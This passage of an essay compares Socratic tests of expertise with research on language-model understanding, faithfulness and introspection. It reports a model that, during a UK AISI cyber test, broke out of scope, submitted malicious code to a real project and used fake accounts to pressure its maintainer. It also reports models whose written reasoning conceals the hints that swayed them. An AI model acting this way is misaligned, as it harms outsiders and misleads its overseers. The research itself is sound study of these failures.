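A model can also use a rule better than it can answer questions about it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured models' knowledge of grammar in two ways, from the probabilities they gave to sentences and from their answers to questions about grammar. The models did better on the first measure, and the researchers call the difference the "inarticulate gap". In the languages with the most training text, the gap fell from 0.473 for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.070 for the largest, both tested before their final training.

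Most people use their native language correctly without being able to explain its rules. They avoid saying "the red big house" but can't state the rule it breaks. The poets Socrates questioned in the *Apology* may also have written well without being able to explain their poems. So either ability can occur without the other, although results from the larger Gemma models suggest that the gap between them may narrow as models improve.

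### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

A more serious gap between answers and actions emerged in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether models could break into computer systems. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, but it also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went outside the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

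In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation to find out why this happened. Models that work on long tasks rely on summaries of what they have done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In some runs they let Mythos 5 carry on with its task, and in others they stopped and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

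With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Six of the seven models often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. Only Opus 5.5 did not attack. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in only three models.

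Plato's Socrates would probably have concluded that Mythos 5 did not know the attack was harmful. In the *Protagoras*, he argues that people who know which of two actions is better will never choose the worse one. Aristotle thought this conflicted with the obvious facts, but he agreed that saying the right thing is weak evidence of knowing it. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people overcome by passion can recite scientific proofs, and that beginners can string together the phrases of a science they don't yet know. He compares such people to actors.

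But ignorance does not explain the pattern of Mythos 5's mistakes very well. It often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If Mythos 5 had simply been confused, it should sometimes have given bad reasons for the opposite conclusion.

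The researchers therefore suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model favors conclusions that would let it finish its task. They also suggest that its training to avoid harm may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. They could not confirm either explanation without more information about how Anthropic trained the model.

The models may also often not have considered the question until someone asked it. In the runs where they attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. A question about harm would have directed them to the relevant facts. This could be tested by asking the question mid-run and then letting the model continue. If it stopped attacking, the problem would have been inattention, but if it attacked anyway, the problem would have been something closer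 to its aims.

In one experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary with the explicit instruction DO NOT ATTACK, and Mythos 5 then attacked in only three of 25 runs. Sixteen pieces of information from which it could have concluded that it should not attack did not have this effect. Mythos 5 drew that conclusion when the researchers asked, but failed to draw it in its work.

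If understanding is the ability to use what one explains, this counts against Mythos 5's understanding of harm, at least during long tasks. But a person who knows that smoking is dangerous and still lights a cigarette understands the danger and lacks the will to act on it. The experiments don't yet show which description fits Mythos 5 better, partly because the replays were simulations and the models sometimes suspected they were. Either way, its answer to a question about harm was a poor guide to what it would do.

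## Does the competence extend to unfamiliar cases and to other people's errors?

In the range argument, Socrates asked how far Ion's ability extended. He never asked Ion to act on what he could explain, something Mythos 5 often failed to do. Someone who knows arithmetic can do new sums and can tell when other people get theirs wrong, but Ion could discuss only Homer. Language models will discuss any poet, so changing the author would not expose a lack of understanding. In harder tests of the same kind, researchers alter a familiar problem to see whether a model can still solve it, or show the model someone else's mistake to see whether it notices.

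### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks and changed a condition in each that people usually take for granted. For example, they asked about chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and about a version of Python that numbers lists from 1 instead of 0. Each task could still be solved the same way, but the answers changed.

Their simplest task was adding two-digit numbers. We normally write numbers in base 10, where the 2 in 27 means two tens. In base 9 it means two nines, and the digit 9 does not exist. This is how to add 27 and 35 in base 9:

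1. Add the last digits. Seven and five make twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so write 3 and carry 1.
2. Add the first digits and the carried 1, which makes 6.
3. The answer is 63.

In base 10 the answer is 62, so anyone who gives 62 has ignored the change of base. A person who understands carrying needs only to carry at nine instead of ten.

To check that the models interpreted each base correctly, the researchers also asked them which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for instance, 20 comes after 18. The table shows how often GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was right.

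| Base | Sums | Sums, when told to think step by step | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 could usually identify when to carry in base 9, but it got most of the sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which appear more often in its training text because programmers use them. Wu and colleagues suggest that when working step by step makes a model less accurate, it may have memorized answers without being able to derive them.

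Another of their results favors GPT-4. When they put 16 worked examples before the question, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. There are 5,184 possible sums, so it could not have copied the answers from the examples. It evidently had a method of addition that it could adapt after seeing examples, though the gap did not close completely. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can do some reasoning and some reciting.

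The study did not test people, who might also make mistakes in base 9 if they had to answer quickly. GPT-4 is very old now, so we can learn little about current models from its scores.

### Altered problems in 2026

Newer models still do worse on some altered problems, but the size of the drop varies greatly. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) used databases in which some facts contradicted the real world. GPT-5.4-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, lost no accuracy on questions that only required reading one entry. Its accuracy fell by 10.13 percentage points on questions that required combining entries, and by 18.92 points on those that required longer reasoning. As with base 9, the model could read the altered fact but did not always use it in later steps. Stronger models did better but also lost some accuracy.

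Changing a problem can make a familiar method fail. A cashier who always picks the largest coin that fits will use the fewest coins in American currency. But if the coins are worth 1, 3 and 4 and the customer is owed 6, this method gives three coins (4, 1 and 1) when two would do (3 and 3). *AlgoBench* (2026) includes altered programming problems that break a shortcut like this one, and others that need a faster method because the input is much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, solved 90.9% of the original problems and 72.7% of the altered ones. GPT-4o solved 72.7% of both. Every score is a multiple of one-eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 problems and that Haiku failed two more after the change.

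Rewording a problem should make no difference to someone who understands it. In an example from the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy on one olympiad problem fell from 100% to 60% when researchers reworded the problem. They chose this example to illustrate a drop, so it does not show how often rewording lowers accuracy.

### Programming in unfamiliar languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) found a much larger drop. It tested five models on 80 short programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. The models then had to solve the same problems in five "esoteric" languages, which are difficult by design and rarely used. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, each a single character, that act on a row of memory cells. Although the models received full documentation,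 the highest score in any of these languages was 11.2%.

The models may have learned to write Python without learning to program, but this result is weaker evidence of that than it seems. Few human programmers could write correct Brainfuck without testing it, and the models had little chance to test theirs. At most, they could see the results of a failed program and revise it, up to five times.

In a follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) set the same problems in four of the languages. This time the models could save files, run programs any number of times and reuse earlier work. The table shows each model's best score in the original study and in the follow-up.

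| Language | GPT-5.4, original | GPT-5.4, follow-up | Kimi K2.5, original | Kimi K2.5, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 could therefore learn to work in all four languages, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 mostly could not. The two models score almost the same on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular test of ordinary programming (78.2% and 76.8%), so their scores on familiar work did not predict how differently they would handle unfamiliar work.

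The strongest models wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck, and rarely wrote it directly. Claude Opus 4.6 once wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand that failed. The model then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems, down from 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64.

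The models showed real competence with an unfamiliar language even though they went back to Python, because their Python programs had to follow Brainfuck's rules to work. A good human programmer would probably use the same trick. But much of that competence depended on having a familiar tool and the chance to test the work.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to teach the method to weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems on its own and still 12 after receiving a written description of the strategy. When the researchers gave it working Python code for common operations, without any solutions, it solved 64. A person who had read the same description might well need working examples too.

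### Adopting an invented fact

The range argument also requires an expert to recognize other people's mistakes. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested something close to this by adding invented facts to school arithmetic problems.

In one example, the model was given a problem with no information about money and asked, "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?" It correctly replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question instead supposed that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied the price by 14 and answered $42. Neither the birthplace nor the price had any basis in the problem, but the model could use the price in a calculation.

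Madiraju tested four models on 150 problems of each kind. These are the results when the invented fact was about someone mentioned in the problem:

| Model | Objected, useless fact | Objected, usable fact | Answered, useless fact | Answered, usable fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
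| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

A model could object and still give an answer, so some responses count in both categories. Madiraju concludes that models tend to check whether they have enough information to answer, and are less likely to check where the information came from.

This is weak evidence that models fail to notice falsehoods, as Madiraju recognizes. Nobody told the models to reject facts that appeared only in the question, and "given that" normally introduces an assumption, so a mathematics teacher would probably answer $42 too.

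Another of Madiraju's experiments avoids this problem. Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest of the Gemma models, had to finish a partly worked solution. When a number from late in the working was missing, the model reached the right answer 97.9% of the time. When the number was wrong, it reached the right answer only 34.5% of the time, although it could have found the mistake by checking the working against the original problem. Across all positions in the working, it pointed out a wrong number in only 34% of cases. Since the model could presumably calculate the number when it was missing, accepting a wrong one suggests that it did not check.

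The four models also judged other solutions. They accepted between 78% and 98.7% of those that lacked a necessary step. Accepting these may be reasonable, because Madiraju asked only whether the answer followed, and a reader can often supply an obvious step. The largest model objected to 29.3% of solutions that contained an invented fact, compared with 2% of sound ones. It could find some bad reasoning, but it missed most of the inventions.

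All four models are small, and the larger ones were less easily misled by a usable fact, so the best current models may do much better. But asking Gemma-4-E2B for more care did not help. When instructed to decide first whether to answer each question, ask for more information or reject it, the model correctly rejected only 5% of self-contradictory questions, down from 30%.

### Writing proofs and finding faults in them

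*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models, including much stronger ones, on ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks. In some tasks the model writes a complete proof, in others it checks one, and in others it fills in a proof's missing steps. The proofs are about abstract symbols, so knowing facts about the world does not help, and a program can check each step.

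Writing a proof and filling a gap in one test different abilities. A model that writes its own proof can choose any route that works, but to fill a gap it has to follow someone else's route and work out what that person needed at each point. Filling a gap is therefore closer to what Socrates expects of an expert, who must be able to follow other speakers as well as talk.

Scores for writing proofs varied widely. On one of the basic tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On a harder one, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 22%. The researchers found that the best models often had a good overall plan for a proof but made mistakes in carrying it out.

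Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often made invalid steps in their own proofs but rejected the same steps when shown them in isolation. For example, it is invalid to argue that since rain makes the track wet and the track is wet, it must have rained, because someone may have watered the track. Similarly, GPT-4o chose "soft" to rhyme with "out" and then denied that the words rhymed.

This complicates Socrates' principle, because a model may be able to recognize a bad step and still take it. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) also reports a gap between producing reasoning and evaluating it, both in leading models and in smaller open ones. Researchers asked the models to grade mathematical solutions strictly on their reasoning. A model that writes a good proof may therefore not notice a bad one, so researchers have to test the two abilities separately.

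### New mathematics

The best evidence that models' competence extends beyond their training text is that they have solved open problems. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. That conjecture is about how little room a needle needs to turn to face every direction, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof on October 26, along with results in computer science and physics.

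The models could not have copied this proof, because nobody had written one. They may have relied on techniques from their training text, but mathematicians also rely on techniques they have learned from others. Unlike the memorized explanation of tides discussed earlier, such a proof is almost impossible to produce without any mathematical ability.

The models must have been good at picking promising steps, because they could not have found the proof just by trying millions of proofs until one happened to work. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten possibilities at each, there are 10^100 sequences to try. OpenAI put the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A checker like this could discard failed proofs, but it does not show which step to try next.

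The amount of computing they used supports this. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 other open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 63% of these were complete solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues say rules out a search by thousands of cooperating agents.

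The model solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave it, or about 9%. That is remarkable for problems no one else had solved, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will solve an easier one. Someone who has proved a hard theorem can normally solve a reworded olympiad problem, but the experiments with altered problems suggest that we shouldn't assume the same of models.

A proof checked in Lean shows that the conclusion follows, provided that the formal version states the problem correctly. Lean does not check the paragraphs in which an author describes the main idea, says why it works or compares it with earlier attempts, so these could be misleading even if every line of the formal proof were correct.

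In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen complains that one of OpenAI's write-ups explains routine definitions at length, then introduces the crucial idea deep in the text as if it were obvious. There was also a Lean proof, but Yuen wrote that it "doesn't give me any understanding." The fault may not lie entirely with the model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's system produced the mathematical arguments for those ten results, but its staff helped prepare the manuscripts.

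This is almost the opposite of Ion's position, since the result is certainly right but the explanation is poor. Many excellent mathematicians write badly, so a poor explanation is weak evidence that the model lacked understanding. A reader who judged by the quality of the paper's explanation would have underestimated the system that found the proof.

OpenAI describes its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they could do many new things with them. Earlier, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called the method "clever"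 and "elegant", and OpenAI reports that the disproof has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science.

Researchers could test how well a model understands its own proof by asking it to use the main idea on a related problem, or by changing one assumption and asking which step now fails. They could also give it a version with a subtle error and see whether it finds the error. Doing well on all of these tests would be much stronger evidence of understanding than the original proof alone.

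### What a charioteer would ask

The same method would work on someone who had explained Nestor's advice about the turning-post (*Iliad* 23.335 onward). For a left turn, the driver leans left, gives the right-hand horse the goad and a loose rein, and keeps the left-hand horse close to the post. A charioteer who had just heard a good explanation of this could ask these questions:

| Question | A good answer | What a bad answer would suggest |
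|---|---|---|
| What changes if the course turns right? | The driver leans right, goads the left-hand horse, gives that horse rein and brings the right-hand horse close to the post. | If the speaker changes only which horse to goad, he has swapped a word without picturing the turn. |
| What if only one horse pulls the chariot? | The driver should still lean in and stay close to the post, but there is no second horse to hold back or urge on. | If he keeps all the advice, he has not connected the goad and the rein to the difference between the horses. |
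| The right-hand horse is on the outside, so the driver goads it. What is missing from this argument? | The outside horse has farther to run, so it must go faster to keep level. | If he finds nothing missing, he may know the conclusion without the reason. |
| Since the left-hand horse has farther to run, how much more rein does it need? | It doesn't have farther to run on a left turn, so it needs no extra rein. | If he suggests an amount, he has accepted a false premise because he could use it. |
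| Another poem says to goad the left-hand horse and hold back the right. Is it good advice? | It is bad advice for a left turn, because the chariot would swing away from the post, but it would suit a right turn. | If he says only that Homer disagrees, he is comparing texts, not judging the driving. |
| A third poem tells a driver with the fastest horses to turn wide. Is that bad advice? | Not necessarily. He would lose some ground but would be less likely to hit the stone. Antilochus has slower horses and can't afford to lose ground. | If he rejects it because it differs from Homer, he is treating Homer as the standard. |

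The charioteer should not reveal which poem is Homer's, and it would be better to put all three pieces of advice into plain prose, because a speaker who knows the *Iliad* by heart would recognize Nestor's words. The poem that recommends a wide turn is important because its advice is unfamiliar but reasonable. Without it, a speaker could do well by rejecting everything that differed from Homer, just as a judge who rejected every proof would catch all the bad ones.

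A single correct answer could also be luck. Someone guessing which horse to goad has an even chance of being right. The question about a right turn is harder to guess because its answer has four parts, and a speaker who chose left or right at random for each would get all four correct only one time in 16. The charioteer could make guessing harder still by asking for reasons.

When testing a language model, the charioteer should ask each question in a new conversation. It would also help to ask the same questions about something less famous than Nestor's speech, such as two oxen pulling a plow round the end of a field. A model might have learned its answers about the chariot from commentaries on Homer, but its training text is less likely to cover the oxen.

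A speaker who answered all of this well could extend the advice to new cases and correct other people's mistakes, so he would understand it in most of the ways that matter, even if he had never held the reins. He might or might not be able to apply it quickly. The charioteer could test this by having him direct a learner from beside the track, since the learner would need the right instruction before the chariot reached the post.

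## Can the speaker say how it reached its answer?

A charioteer could learn much about how well a speaker understands Nestor's advice without asking how he reached his answers, but Plato often expects more of an expert. In the *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), Socrates says that cookery is not an art, because cooks cannot explain the nature of what they use or why it has the effects it does (465a). A cook may know that people enjoy honey cakes, but a doctor can also explain what honey does to the body and why a certain patient should avoid it.

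Ion does badly by this standard. He asks Socrates why he can talk only about Homer, and when the first answer doesn't satisfy him, he asks again (533c). In an introduction reprinted by Standard Ebooks, Benjamin Jowett, the Victorian translator of Plato, complained that Ion "cannot explain the nature of his own art".

### Is the standard fair?

Sharples (1994), in *Plato on Democracy and Expertise*, says that Socrates' claim looks highly implausible at first sight and that cooks might well be indignant at it. A cook whose sauces never curdle surely knows something, even if she can't say why. A blog post, *Two Kinds Of Knowledge In Plato's Gorgias* (2013), suggests a milder reading, in which a knack is a kind of knowledge that lacks only knowledge of reasons.

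Many skilled people are in the cook's position. To turn left at speed, a cyclist first steers slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Many cyclists deny doing this, though they do it every day. They can still ride, but they would give a beginner bad advice, so the ability to explain matters more for people who teach or advise. That includes Ion, who claims to interpret Homer for an audience.

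Socrates' standard at 465a requires a doctor to explain her remedy but not to report her own thought processes, so she can meet it even if she first reached the diagnosis on a hunch. Most experiments on language models apply a harder standard by testing whether a model can correctly report what produced its answer.

### Hints that change the answer

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and their explanations defended A without mentioning the pattern. Biases like this one lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

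Anthropic researchers extended the method to models that reason at length before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later used the same kinds of hint on 12 models whose internal numbers anyone can download. Young's version works like this:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question with four options and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favors a particular wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
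3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answer switches in which the reasoning mentioned the hint. In the Anthropic study, it was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of candor.

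Young's rates were much higher. The table shows eight of the 12 models. For the first column, a Claude model judged the reasoning. For the second, a program looked for telltale words such as "professor", and three other models voted on any reasoning without them. The last column shows how often such words appeared in the final answer, which is what a user normally reads.

| Model | Acknowledged hint, Claude's judgment | Acknowledged hint, second method | Hint words in final answer |
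|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

Qwen3.5 ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, mainly because the Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the word search accepted any mention of it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the word search found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases and the Claude judge in only 53.9%. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often went on to argue for the professor's answer as if they had reached it independently.

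DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model. Each rate therefore describes how the model did on a particular test, not a fixed property of the model.

Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, since an unsure model might choose C the second time anyway and would then have nothing to acknowledge. Young's data give a rough estimate of how often this happened. When the hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, the models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If chance produced as many switches with the other hints, it had little effect on most results. But it could explain up to 186 of the roughly 420 unacknowledged switches after the hint that the model had chosen the option in an earlier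 conversation. That hint had the lowest faithfulness rate, 35.5%.

The low figures in the last column may only reflect the fact that the models were instructed to select exactly one answer and weren't asked to justify it. Young takes the figures as a sign that models suppress what they have recognized in their reasoning, but a student who writes "C" on an exam isn't hiding anything by leaving out how she chose it. Asking each model afterwards why it picked that option would be more revealing.

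Models that reason before answering seem to be more open about what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that they significantly more often mention the cues that swayed them than models that don't reason first. We know less about the newest commercial models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, no leading developer had published a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish some, measure faithfulness differently from each other.

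### People who don't know what moved them

Psychologists used hints on people long before anyone tried them on models. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord, making it sway. They typically found the solution within a minute, but most did not mention the swaying cord when he asked how they had thought of it. One, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

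Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson retold this experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) and added several of their own. In one, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, almost all said no.

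Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices. When asked for a reason, they give one that would make sense, such as the quality of a stocking's knit, and an outsider could guess it just as well. Later psychologists have disputed how widely this conclusion applies. It seems much less plausible for someone doing long division, who can report each step as she takes it.

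So a failure to mention a hint does not distinguish models from people or show that the speaker lacks understanding. Maier's professor, who described imagining monkeys, was probably wrong about how he reached his solution, but the solution worked, and he presumably understood why a weighted cord swings back.

### Carrying the one

With language models, researchers can sometimes compare an explanation with the calculation that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does the sum mentioned earlier, 36 plus 59. The model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. But if someone asks how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1.

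Anthropic suggests that the model learned to do addition separately from learning to explain it. It learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but nobody had written down how to add inside a neural network, so it developed its own method during training. If that is right, the model describes carrying because that is how people answer the same question. The shoppers may have mentioned the knit for a similar reason.

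The answer is false as a self-explanation but good as a subject explanation, since carrying the one does give 95 and shows why no other result is possible. Mathematicians regularly publish tidy proofs that leave out the diagrams and wrong turns they went through to find them, and nobody thinks they understand the theorem any less.

In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and its written steps matched what the researchers found inside the model, including the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done the calculation although the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to find steps that would lead to it.

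The cosine is a much more serious failure than the sum. The only support for that answer was a calculation that apparently never took place, so a reader had no good reason to accept it. The researchers may have missed the calculation, because their method reveals only part of what the model computes, even on short prompts. They also needed a few hours to understand a prompt of a few dozen words, so nobody can check ordinary conversations this way.

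### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

An easier test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the speaker will do next. If a doctor says she diagnosed heart disease mainly because of a patient's age, we should expect her to diagnose a similar but much younger patient differently. Early results with models were poor. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped people predict the model's answers.

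Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, repeated the test with 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a judgment about a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then tried to predict its judgment on a real case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. If a₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and a₁ their accuracy with it, the score is:

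gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

Suppose the predictors were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them. The explanations would have corrected six of every 20 mistakes, a gain of 0.30. The actual gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the models tested, so explanations helped for every model, but most of the predictors' mistakes remained.

Mayne and colleagues also tested something close to Nisbett and Wilson's claim that an outsider could guess the reasons just as well. They asked other models that had given the same answers to explain them. The original model's explanations helped the predictors more, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contained some information about the model that wrote them, not just reasons anyone might give.

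Some explanations were badly misleading. Between about 6% and 15% of the time, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading one. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so its choice probably wasn't based on the principle it gave. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

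Unlike that case, most of the misleading explanations do not look like concealed bias. When the models guessed a person's income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if the two cases differed in education, while a difference in sex or race had almost no effect. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most important facts, as people often do when they weigh several things at once.

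### Looking inward

Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that models have some access to themselves. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this more directly in 2025. He recorded the pattern of numbers that a concept produced inside a model, for example by comparing text in capital letters with the same text in lower case. He then added it to the model's internal numbers during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Sometimes the model replied that it did, and that the thought was about loudness or shouting. It could not have inferred this from its own writing, because it hadn't yet written anything about shouting.

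The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed planted thoughts only about 20% of the time. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) describes the ability as real but "highly unreliable and context-dependent". This success rate is a poor basis for trusting a model's account of how it reached an ordinary answer, but the successes do refute the view that every such account must be guesswork.

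Babu and colleagues also describe a dispute about what should count as introspection. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and a model can correctly infer that its temperature is high if its writing is wild. Some researchers accept this as a minimal case of introspection. Others object that anyone who read the same text could make the same inference, so the model has no special access. Ion's evidence about himself is similar, since anyone sitting next to him could also see that he dozes when people discuss Hesiod.

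Models also have to detect whether they have the information to answer a question. Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer by default, and that a signal for familiar names switches this default off. Claude therefore named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers switched on the signal for a known answer, Claude consistently answered that Batkin played chess. A similar error can occur without tampering when Claude recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. A confident answer then shows only that the name was familiar. Ion, who wakes up whenever someone mentions Homer, may also be mistaking familiarity for knowledge.

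The Quine Test is about a model's description of its general preferences. Ten models answered 110 questions that forced a choice, such as whether a headline should use a memorable rounded figure or the exact one. Each model also wrote a description of itself. The researchers gave this description to other models as instructions and measured how closely their choices matched those of the model that wrote it. A score of 1 means identical choices. Two runs of the same model scored 0.979, and two different models scored about 0.89.

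On average, the self-descriptions brought other models no closer to the author. In one pair the score fell from 0.886 to 0.831. The other models could imitate the author, because their scores rose to between 0.955 and 0.960 when they received a list of the author's actual answers.

Babu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show the self-descriptions were false. A woman may truthfully write that she values honesty and clear writing, but a friend who reads this still won't know which figure she would put in a headline. Descriptions that another model wrote from the original model's recorded choices did not help either, so the problem may lie in short descriptions generally rather than in models' knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues asked for something easier, the reasons for one decision as a guide to a very similar one, which may explain their better results.

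### False accounts and good reasons

An account of how someone reached an answer can be true even if they understand nothing. In the hint experiments, a model might write that it was choosing C because a professor recommended it. This explanation would be faithful but would show no understanding of the question. Ian, the boy who relays a technician's instructions over the telephone, could truthfully say that he was repeating what he had heard. And if Socrates is right about inspiration, Ion gives a true account of himself when he agrees to be called divine, though in doing so he admits that he lacks knowledge.

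The reverse is also possible, as the sum and the two cords illustrate. Whether a false account counts against the speaker's understanding depends mainly on whether its reasons are good. Carrying the one is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, whatever happened inside Claude. The hinted answers were all wrong, so any argument for them had to contain a mistake. A model that argues for B without a hint, and for C when told that a professor prefers C, can evidently argue plausibly for either. Its argument for B is therefore weak evidence that it understands the subject, even if B is right.

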